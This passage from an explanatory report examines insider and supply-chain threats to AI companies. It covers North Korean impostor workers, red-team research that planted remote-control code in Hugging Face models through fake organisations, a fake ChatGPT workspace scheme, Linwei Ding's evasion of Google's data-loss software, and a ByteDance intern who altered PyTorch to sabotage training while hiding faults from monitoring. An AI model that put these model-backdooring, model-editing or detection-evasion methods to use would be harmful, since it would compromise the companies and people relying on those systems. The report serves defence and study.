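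An AI company could also take on an impostor through a supplier. Impostors often get in through contract work, according to the FBI (2025), and a company that uses a contractor may be relying on someone else's checks. McKenzie alleges that one US staffing agency, which offers start-ups engineers for AI automation, is a front for the group with the callers.

The workers have continued to find jobs since the 2025 prosecutions. In July 2026 the FBI discovered one working for a US federal agency, but it has not said what systems the worker could reach. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports the first publicly disclosed case at a South Korean company, which had hired a suspected North Korean the year before and given him development work.

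### Wages, theft and tampering

Most of these workers take the jobs to earn money. Hindustan Times' *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes* profiles Anton Koh, who worked up to 16 hours a day in a crowded dormitory in China. His superiors tracked each man's earnings and reviewed them every month. The regime takes up to 90 percent of a worker's earnings, according to a human-rights campaigner who interviewed Koh and other defectors. A group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions violations estimates that North Korea's cyber workers brought in up to $800 million in 2024.

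A worker under that kind of pressure has a good reason to do the job well and avoid attention. But Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, told CyberScoop that the workers can also steal intellectual property, disrupt networks or extort their employers if the regime orders them to. The FBI has found cases in which workers took company data or passwords, and some then demanded money.

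The closest known case to tampering with a model is in the second of the June 2025 indictments. According to prosecutors, a blockchain company in Atlanta hired Kim Kwang Jin under a stolen identity around December 2020. After coming to trust him, the company gave him work involving its cryptocurrency. In March 2022 he changed the source code of two smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and sent himself about $740,000.

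Kim waited about fifteen months before altering the code, which then paid him immediately. Poisoning a model would rarely pay so quickly, because the attacker would have to wait for the company to train and release the model, and then find a way to profit from its misbehaviour. Poisoning is therefore a poor fit for workers who have to bring in money every month, though it could suit a state that wanted to do damage.

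No worker in this scheme is publicly known to have poisoned a model or its training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders have the opportunity to do so. The lack of known cases is limited evidence that none occurred, because investigators may not have searched for poisoning. The indictment lists what "Lan Duc N." copied from Company C, but includes nothing about whether anyone reviewed the code and data that the three engineers could change.

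## Fake company workspaces on Hugging Face and ChatGPT

Without being hired, an attacker can set up a workspace in a company's name on a site its staff already use and let real employees bring their work there. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because employees who are authorized to read the files upload them. Two well-documented examples are a research project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and an attack through ChatGPT by people who remain unidentified.

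### Engineers who asked to join

Adrian Wood works on the red team at Dropbox, simulating attacks to find weaknesses. On Hugging Face, any user can create an "organisation", a shared space where colleagues keep their models and datasets. Wood found that he could register one under almost any available company name. On his blog, 5stars217 (2023), he explained that he had only wanted the names to make his uploads look more credible, but software and machine-learning engineers from those companies soon found the pages and asked to join.

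This happened repeatedly with different companies. Wood let the engineers in and gave them permission to upload. As the administrator, he could read and change whatever they put there, including anything they had marked as private.

He could also have invited people. Hugging Face sends the invitation email itself, so it looks official. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024) calls fake organisations the most effective way he has found to get a malicious model in front of people.

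Wood doesn't say in his posts or interviews how many organisations he registered or how many employees joined. In *Confused Learning*, an ITSPmagazine podcast episode, he said he had taken the names of Dropbox and some companies with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Mary Walker, a Dropbox colleague with a background in malware analysis, also took part in the interview and presented the research with him at the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2024.

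The accounts also give little detail about what the employees uploaded. PromptRiskDB's *Impersonation*, a page that reproduces records from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise and refers only to models. A fuller record on the same site describes the models as private. None of the accounts mentions a dataset, though Wood would have had the same access to any dataset the employees uploaded.

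Hugging Face lets an organisation show a "verified" badge if its administrator's email address matches the company's web domain. Wood's pages had no badge, which might have warned the engineers, but they joined anyway. Wood was unaware of the badge for most of the project, and the engineers may not have known about it either. A list of approved platforms with links to the company's official pages would have let them check whether the pages were genuine.

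### How altered models could flow back

An attacker who runs a fake organisation can copy the private models that employees upload to it. The attacker can also replace one of these models with an altered version and wait for the employee's colleagues to download it. Someone who uploads a malicious model under an unknown name first has to persuade people to try it, whereas the colleagues already use this model and believe that a co-worker uploaded it.

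Wood also tested this second step. He hid a remote-control program in models and delivered the full program only to the target's network addresses, so that strangers who downloaded the same file wouldn't run it. When a company loaded the model, the program started inside its machine-learning pipeline, the chain of automated steps that trains and tests its models. The pipeline is an unusually good place for an intruder to start because it needs access to the company's data to work. Wood told ITSPmagazine that he also had write access to internal model registries. He thinks this is typical, since a training process has to save the finished model somewhere.

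According to PromptRiskDB, Wood searched system settings and notebooks for passwords and access keys. It describes copying them out and searching the company for more models only as things he could have done. None of the accounts reports that he took any training data.

Wood then tested how hard it would be to change what a language model treats as fact. Using a free tool for editing finished models, he got a version of Meta's Llama 2 to name Sydney as the capital of Australia. He told ITSPmagazine that he did this through his remote access and that it was surprisingly easy. As in Hawkins's exercise, this was tampering with a finished model, and Wood didn't demonstrate data poisoning.

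Walker pointed out in the same interview that companies use such tools for legitimate corrections. Even with a complete log, a security team would therefore know only that somebody had edited the model, and would still have to work out whether the edit was legitimate.

One company detected an early version of Wood's program. Its investigator wrote that the behaviour might be normal for machine-learning training and suggested checking with the person who was training the model, but nobody followed up. The monitoring software had worked, but the alert failed because unfamiliar programs are so common on these machines that the analyst could easily explain this one. This is a single anecdote from the attacker's side, but it is rare evidence of how a real security team reacted.

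Wood recommends keeping a record of where every version of a model came from, including its datasets and tests. A file that had changed without any recorded experiment would then stand out. He argues that companies that train on Europeans' personal data should already have part of such a record, because they may have to retrain a model when someone asks to have their information removed. He admits that few companies have managed to keep such a record even for ordinary software.

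### Why loading a model file can run code

To run a model, a computer needs the model's weights and information about how to arrange them and what calculations to do with them. Some file formats store this information as instructions that the computer carries out while it loads the file.

The best-known example is pickle, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding the object, and one of those steps can call a function that starts another program. An attacker can add such a step and leave the rest of the file intact, so the model still works normally. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024) mentions a model of this kind that the security company JFrog discovered on Hugging Face. The model gave attackers full control of the machine that loaded it.

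Wood instead used the "Lambda layer" in Keras, the machine-learning library whose name one of the fake recruiters borrowed. Developers use this layer for small calculations, but it accepts almost any Python code. It runs that code on data passing through the model, so Wood's program ran whenever somebody trained or used the model. Walker later wrote bhakti, a free tool listed on the OffSec ML Wiki that searches certain types of model for layers that run code.

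Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how they are laid out. The software that opens the file supplies its own instructions, so it runs nothing from the file. This removes the danger that pickle and similar formats pose, and a company can require Safetensors by refusing to load any other format. Wood, who recommends Safetensors, expected in 2023 that most companies wouldn't block the riskier formats, or that engineers would demand exceptions.

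The Safetensors format doesn't show whether somebody has altered a model's weights. The edited Llama 2 would still answer "Sydney" if Wood had saved it in that format, and a model trained on poisoned data would also keep its poisoned behavior.

Some models also come with Python files, which Hugging Face's software can download and run if the `trust_remote_code` setting is on. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, an academic paper, warns that developers often hard-code this permission into their programs. A company that accepts only Safetensors files can still run code written by strangers if it leaves the setting on.

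Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face* describes several malicious models that the site had not flagged. The security company ReversingLabs found the models, which gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them.

### Real impostors on Hugging Face

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisations on Hugging Face that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several hosted malicious code. Protect AI, which sells a model scanner, found them while checking more than 500,000 models.

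A model published in the name of the retailer Alshaya Group collected the user's system settings, which can include access keys, and sent them to an outside server. Hugging Face's scan had raised no warning. Another organisation, "facebook-llama", imitated Meta's official page and used the remote-code setting to run its own files. According to Protect AI, people can easily overlook a missing verification badge on the website. A program that downloads a model automatically gets no sign of whether the publisher is verified.

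These impostors targeted outsiders who trusted a famous name. Protect AI doesn't report that any employee at the companies joined the pages or uploaded work to them, so Wood's research is the only evidence here that employees will do so.

It is also hard to tell how many malicious uploads come from criminals. According to OODA Loop, Protect AI found more than 3,000 malicious files when it began scanning the site. But Wood recognised some of his own work in articles about malicious models, and in March 2024 he suspected that many came from bounty hunters and other red teams.

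In a 2026 case that looks plainly criminal, a page called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" copied a genuine OpenAI project. It reached first place in Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). The security company HiddenLayer identified the page on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. The page distributed a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and information about the victim's computer, according to Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*. The figure of 244,000 downloads doesn't measure how many people ran the program, and neither report says that anyone lost a dataset.

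An attacker can sometimes use an organisation's real name instead of a lookalike. Unit 42 found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the name. Any program that still fetches a model by that name may then download the new owner's file. Wood advises companies to check who holds their name on the site and claim it if it is free, as many already do with web addresses that resemble their own.

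### Invitations to "Push Security Inc"

In June 2026, employees of Push Security, which makes browser security software, received several waves of emails inviting them to join an OpenAI organisation called "Push Security Inc", which had no connection to the company. Jennings, the company's head of research and development, accepted an invitation to see where it led and describes what happened in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* (2026). A "tenant" is one customer's separate area within an online service.

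The attackers registered with outside email addresses, including Gmail accounts, and used OpenAI's normal invitation feature, so OpenAI's system sent the emails from its genuine address. The emails passed every standard sender check and contained no malicious link or attachment for a filter to find. By contrast, the conventional phishing emails that OpenAI's staff received in 2024 carried a suspicious file.

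The email did include the warning "The inviter's email domain, gmail.com, does not match your domain, pushsecurity.com". Jennings considers a single line easy to miss in an otherwise polished email from a familiar company. The reader also has to work out from the mismatched domains that the whole organisation might be fake, and an employee who knows that a colleague sometimes uses a private account could find an innocent explanation.

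Jennings joined the workspace with one click. He had opened the link in a separate browser where he wasn't logged in to ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't ask him for a password or a second proof of identity. Inside, he found an account in the name of Push's chief executive and a billing card, a Visa that he believes was stolen. The card would have helped the deception, because without it employees might have seen a request for payment and asked colleagues who had set up the account.

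The attackers had given everyone they invited the "Owner" role, with full administrative access. This helped Push, because Jennings could see the list of invited colleagues and confirm that none of the others had joined. Some hadn't noticed the email, and the attackers had the wrong address for others.

### What the attackers could have collected

Nobody has seen the attackers steal anything through the fake workspace, so their aim can only be inferred. Jennings thinks they wanted employees to use it for ordinary work. As administrators, the attackers could then have monitored that work through usage logs and the requests the company's programs sent to OpenAI's models. Their effort supports his view, since someone who only wanted to send spam would have had little reason to research individual employees or attach a card.

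Jennings suggests that the attackers could also have filled shared projects with malicious links, or with hidden instructions that made ChatGPT misuse an employee's connected email or cloud storage. In a version of the attack that Push published in 2023, the fake workspace sends employees to a fake login page that collects their passwords. Jennings doubts this would work easily on ChatGPT, because OpenAI requires a company to prove it owns its web domain before it can connect its own login system. OpenAI didn't require the same proof from someone who only wanted to use the company's name.

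A machine-learning team would probably lose only fragments, such as training code that an engineer wanted to debug or a few records pasted in as an example, because a large training set would rarely pass through a chat window. Unlike Wood's organisations on Hugging Face, the fake workspace gave the attackers no direct way to alter the company's own data or models. They would first have had to use it to get passwords or control of a connected service.

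Push says that none of its own data was exposed. Some of its customers received similar invitations, and Jennings doesn't say whether any of them accepted. SC Media's *Attackers create deceptive OpenAI tenants to steal company data* doesn't name a victim either. Push's staff research this kind of attack and noticed it immediately, but most security teams can't see which outside workspaces employees have joined, so another company could have lost material without finding out.

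### What the platforms have changed

OpenAI had some warning that people were abusing the feature. In January 2026, the security company Kaspersky reported that scammers were creating OpenAI organisations and typing their message into the name field so that OpenAI's system would send it in the invitation. Zawya reports that the messages included misleading links and phone numbers. Push received its invitations about five months later.

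Neither Jennings nor SC Media mentions any change by OpenAI since then. Jennings wants platforms to require proof of domain ownership before anyone can use a company's name, and to make their warnings more prominent. He also suggests letting business customers restrict which organisations their staff can join. In the meantime, Push has set up mail rules to block similar invitations and advises employees to check any invitation through an internal channel before accepting it.

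In 2024, Wood made similar requests of Hugging Face, proposing that invitations come from the sender's own email address and that anyone registering a company's name need an email address at that company. The later reports cited here don't mention Hugging Face adopting either proposal, but they do show it removing fake pages after researchers report them. Unit 42 told Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft about the reuse of deleted names, and says the underlying problem remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

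## Linwei Ding's theft of AI files from Google

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files that his job allowed him to open. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. Most of the detail about his method comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced a shorter indictment from March 2024. The indictment is the prosecution's account, and the verdict does not confirm every detail in it.

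### One employer and two start-ups

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to Mint, he had come to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several other Silicon Valley companies. At Google he wrote software that helped graphics processors, or GPUs, run machine-learning work efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models that ran there.

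On 21 May 2022 Ding began uploading such information to a personal Google Cloud account. About three weeks later he received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a Chinese start-up that planned to make software for speeding up machine learning. The emails showed that Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. He still worked for Google and never told it about the other job.

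By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He kept this from Google too. In November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at a conference run by MiraclePlus, a programme that supports young companies. Five days later he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's platform of ten thousand processors. The document included the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

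Prosecutors argued at trial that Ding copied files as the business needed them. In their closing argument, they said he uploaded more documents when potential investors in China wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

### How the copying got past Google's software

Google's data-loss prevention software logged certain transfers to and from its network, but Ding copied the contents of files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those instead of the original files. He copied diagrams as well as text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

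The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that this got Ding past the software but doesn't explain which check it defeated. Such software typically recognises a confidential file by where it is stored, by a label attached to it, or by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A PDF made from somebody's notes is a new file that doesn't come from the protected folder, lacks the label, and has a different fingerprint. A program that searches the text could in principle catch it because the words are the same, but many harmless engineering documents use the same vocabulary. The destination may also have helped, since an upload from Google's network to Google's own cloud service is unlikely to have looked unusual.

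Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that some of the original documents carried no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. If he was right, software that relied on labels would have missed some of these files even if Ding had not copied their contents into Apple Notes.

Google's network logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nothing prompted anyone to read the logs until the end of December 2023, when Google's investigators searched his network history. They found uploads spanning a year, the first made 19 months earlier. The logs had enough detail to reconstruct the theft.

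### Why the reported number of files varies

News reports give different figures for the size of the theft. The figure of more than 500 files comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), and the figure of more than 1,000 files comes from the superseding indictment. The figure of more than 2,000 pages describes the evidence at trial and appears in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

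Two other reports help reconcile them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) gives the number of documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total for everything Ding transferred.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
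|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Justice, March 2024 indictment | More than 500 files | Confidential files in his personal account |
| U.S. Department of Justice, February 2025 indictment | More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account |
| U.S. Department of Justice, January 2026 press release | More than 2,000 pages | Confidential pages containing trade secrets |
| Bloomberg Government, on the verdict | 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors called trade secrets |
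| Courthouse News, on a hearing after the trial | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he transferred |

The 2,000 pages are probably the 105 documents, and the other 12,000 or so pages were confidential material that prosecutors did not charge as trade secrets. The two indictments cover the same account and dates, and the second doesn't explain why its figure is so much higher. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements mentions 14,000 "files", which looks like a mistake for pages.

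### December 2023

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. This time Google noticed, although the U.S. Department of Justice doesn't say in the indictment how. A Google investigator questioned him, and on 8 December he said he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and didn't intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. He didn't mention the first account, which still held more than 1,000 files.

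He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. In the two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He made this second copy after signing the statement. Google had relied on his word when it could have checked its logs. Searching the logs on 8 December for his earlier uploads would probably have revealed the theft three weeks sooner, before the files reached his personal computer.

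Ding's appearance at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive exposed him. Google learned of it on about 29 December, then suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his history. Security staff collected the laptop and a mobile device from his home on 4 January, and the FBI searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

### The colleague who scanned his badge

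At about the same time, Google's investigators reviewed camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's access badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for periodic scans while he was travelling so that he would seem to be working from the office. Bloomberg Government identifies the employee as one of Ding's former interns. The indictment charged only Ding, and the court papers don't show how much the employee knew about Ding's reasons. The employee may have thought the scans were just covering for a long holiday.

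Google used badge scans as evidence of where employees were, although a scan shows only that a card was at a door. Ding's attendance record would have shown him at his American office on three days that week, including the day he signed his statement to the investigator. The false scans were also relevant to his network access, because Google automatically limited what employees could reach while travelling in China and told staff to report remote work from abroad. The scans made it look as if Ding had no such work to report.

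Google also compared badge records with logins. If an employee's account connected from an internet address in one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. This check should have made the deception riskier for Ding, because logging in from a Chinese address on a day when his badge was scanned in the United States would have created such a mismatch.

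The indictment doesn't record whether he logged in on those days, whether he disguised his IP address or whether the system raised an alert. If he stayed offline, the system had nothing to compare with the scan. If he connected through an American IP address, the two false records would have agreed and made his story more convincing. The check works only if at least one of the records is true. The camera was more useful because it showed who was holding the card, but Google examined the footage only after it suspected him.

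The badge scans hid Ding's absence and his work for Zhisuan, but they can't explain how his copying went undetected, because he made the last of the main uploads in May 2023, seven months before the first scan in the footage. It is unclear from the court papers whether Google knew about his five months in China the previous winter, or whether anybody used his badge then.

### Fourteen convictions, seven of them overturned

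After an 11-day trial, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, with one of each for every category of stolen information. The espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the foreign government did not have to have ordered the theft.

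Ding uploaded the charged trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came later, from the autumn and winter of 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and Zhisuan planned to offer its services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors tried to overcome this problem by arguing that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

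On 20 August the judge overturned the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, and wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

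The seven theft convictions stand. In June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). The judge also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026).

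On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint and NDTV Profit report the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In his August ruling he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

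On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to impose sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026). The department says MiraclePlus provided seed money in return for a share of Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a November 2023 agreement that granted a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan, but this doesn't establish whether Zhisuan received any money.

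The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*. Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Both reports are from October 2026, and neither mentions a decision on either appeal.

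### What the theft cost Google

Citing expert witnesses, prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, on which Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars. Ding had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's technology. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chip maker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

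The defence answered that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. It also disputed that they were secret. Some of the information was already public in patents, and more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents.

The two accounts of the harm are compatible, because prosecutors described what a competitor could do with the files and the defence described what Ding had done with them. To convict him of theft, the jury had to find that he knew it would injure Google, but not that the injury had happened. The theft seems to have posed a real danger but done little proven damage. None of the reports cited here identifies a chip or product based on the files, and Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct.

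The defence's figure of 160,000 is useful to security teams, even though it did not win the case. It is hard to reconcile with the indictment's statement that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to the subject, unless the restriction covered only some of the documents. The verdict means that the jury considered Google's precautions legally reasonable, which is a lower standard than limiting each file to the people who need it. Ding worked on GPU software, yet three of the seven categories concerned TPUs, Google's separate line of AI chips, and two concerned a network card. Tighter access limits might have kept some of those files from him, but probably not the GPU documents he needed for his work.

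### What the same method could take from a dataset

The seven categories cover chip designs, the machines built around the chips, the software that runs them and the network card. None covers training data, model weights or the code that trains a particular model. The indictment describes the other files in Ding's account only as confidential, so some could have related to training data, but no charge or report cited here suggests that any did.

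Copying through a notes application would be far too slow for stealing a large training set. Ding moved about 14,000 pages in just under a year, or around 40 a day, which is seven million words at 500 words a page. Large language models learn from trillions of words, and copying one trillion at Ding's pace would take more than 100,000 years. The method would be even less practical for large collections of images or sound recordings. To steal a whole dataset, a thief would have to copy it directly from storage, which, as with model weights, is easier to notice.

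Some valuable data is small, however. Fourteen thousand pages could hold thousands of expert-written answers used to fine-tune a model, a confidential set of test questions, or patients' records. They could certainly hold the documents that explain how a company selects, filters and mixes its training data, which might save a competitor more work than part of the data itself. An employee who can read this material on a screen can copy it the way Ding did, and the resulting PDF would look much like any other.

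Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of altering anything in Google's systems, as an insider out to sabotage a model would.

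## Sabotage and poisoning by insiders: the ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 after he interfered with his colleagues' training runs. He has since admitted part of what ByteDance accuses him of, but the two sides still disagree about how much he did and for how long. An appeal in the company's lawsuit was pending in mid-October 2026.

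### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The story began in October 2024 with rumours on Chinese social media that an intern had disrupted a system of more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost ByteDance millions of dollars. Lv's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions another claim, that he had used malware from Hugging Face.

ByteDance responded on 19 October on Toutiao, its news platform. It admitted that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, in Futurism's translation. He worked on the commercialisation technology team, which develops ByteDance's advertising technology, according to the South China Morning Post. The company said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, and that it had reported him to his university and to industry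 associations. It also denied the figure of 8,000 processors and called the rumoured losses "grossly exaggerated", according to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*.

Two days after the denial, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) still presented the rumoured $10 million of damage as fact in its headline. The closest ByteDance has come to giving a figure is its claim in a Beijing court in November for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). Plaintiffs tend to ask for more than they can prove, so the company's own estimate of the harm was probably no more than about a tenth of the figure in the headline.

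Insurance Journal (2024) named the intern as Tian Keyu and described the target as infrastructure for training large language models. That description conflicts with ByteDance's statement and with later accounts that the affected projects generated images and video.

### What the intern admits

Tian at first denied the accusations in online posts and blamed other interns for the faults, according to Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), a Chinese article on the case. But in October 2026, after his new company had raised nearly $30 million, he told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, as IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* reports.

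Tian gave more detail in a podcast released on 12 October, saying that a new intern had taken processors others were using and stopped their programs, picking on the quieter members of the group. The group complained to its leader, but nothing changed. Tian then had GPT, OpenAI's language model, write a program that stopped or froze the new intern's jobs. He says he used it about five times in roughly ten days and never touched anyone else's experiments. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he conceded that the other intern had administrator rights and had acted more openly than he did. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that he has apologised to ByteDance but says he is not the villain of the rumours.

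Less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, former colleagues published a long statement contradicting it. Five of them signed it, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) appears to be based on a version with three names, and it checked those three people's backgrounds. All three had been ByteDance interns, and two were joint first authors of the paper on one of the affected projects.

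ByteDance had set out its own version in an internal notice of 5 November 2024, which 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | Training jobs of research projects | One intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Altered training software, disguised as random faults |

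All three versions agree that Tian deliberately disrupted a colleague's training jobs. The rest remains an allegation, though much better supported than the anonymous posts of 2024. The former colleagues are identifiable and cite login records and files. But their own work suffered, and none of the reports cited here describes an independent examination of the files. ByteDance's notice supports them on one point, the duration, since even its shorter period is several times longer than the ten days Tian admits to.

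The motive is disputed too. ByteDance said he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. Tian says he never lacked processors himself. Z Finance finds his explanation hard to believe, because LlamaGen used fewer than 100 processors and ran into trouble before the team began competing for them. The methods his colleagues describe would also have tied up processors, because a job that freezes, unlike one that stops, can hold its processors until somebody notices.

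### A breach of contract

The court of first instance found Tian in breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a sixteenth of what it had asked for. It rejected the separate claim for 8 million yuan in damages and the demand for an apology. Reports differ on whether the award includes his pay. 凤凰网科技 reports that he lost all his internship wages in addition to the 500,000 yuan, but it also quotes Tian saying that the 500,000 yuan consists of three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

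ByteDance appealed. Tian says the award is fair. The ruling confirms that he broke his contract, but the reports don't include the court's conclusions about how long the sabotage lasted or its methods, so they can't be used to settle his dispute with his colleagues.

### Why nobody suspected a person

Large training runs often fail even when nobody interferes with them. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, or one every three hours, and attributes most of them to hardware. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 800 would stop about every two and a half days.

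Goku ran on about a hundred machines with several hundred processors, according to Z Finance, whose timeline comes mainly from the former colleagues. At first it stopped every two or three days, which hardware faults alone could explain, but later it ran for only two or three hours between restarts. Comparing it with other clusters might have raised suspicion then, but Goku was a new project, and engineers expect new code to crash.

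The symptoms also pointed to hardware. Ninety-nine machines would run normally while one produced absurd values. When engineers removed that machine and tested it alone, it passed. Sometimes a single process stopped and left all the other processors waiting.

The former colleagues attribute these faults to files they say they found in Tian's personal directory on 31 July 2024. Some made the model learn in the wrong direction or take steps that were too big, while the monitoring screens showed normal values. Others very occasionally made one machine lose synchronization with the rest. Another hid the numerical errors that would normally halt a run, so a ruined model could keep training for days.

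Engineers usually find a fault by repeating it, which means running the same code on the same data in the same order. The colleagues say one alteration changed the order on every run, so the team could not reproduce the faults. When a run went well after a repair, the team could not tell whether the repair had worked or the fault had not occurred that time.

LlamaGen, the first project affected, had shown subtler problems. From mid-March 2024, its images degenerated into blotches of colour. The lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. Months later, the team found code that had added noise to the component that turns text into numbers, while leaving the usual statistics looking normal. By then the lead researcher had fixed the problem, without understanding it, by downloading a fresh copy of the component and locking it.

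Tian also took part in the daily meetings about Goku's faults and was in the chat group where engineers discussed what they would test next. His former colleagues believe he used what he learned there to stay ahead of them. This is an inference, but anyone in his position would have known which explanations the team had ruled out. Meanwhile, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock.

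On 30 July, partly by luck, an engineer examining a faulty machine noticed changes in its installed copy of PyTorch, the training library. Reviewing the team's own code would not have revealed them, because they were in standard software that everyone assumed was intact. Login records showed that only the machine's owners and Tian had logged in to it. When his manager asked why he had, Tian said it was to study the code.

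Two ordinary controls could have stopped the sabotage much earlier. Z Finance describes the login as outside Tian's authority, yet the machine accepted it, so the limits on access either didn't exist or didn't work. Regularly comparing the installed software with the official version would also have exposed the altered library. As at Google, the logs contained important evidence before anyone looked at them.

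### How this differs from data poisoning

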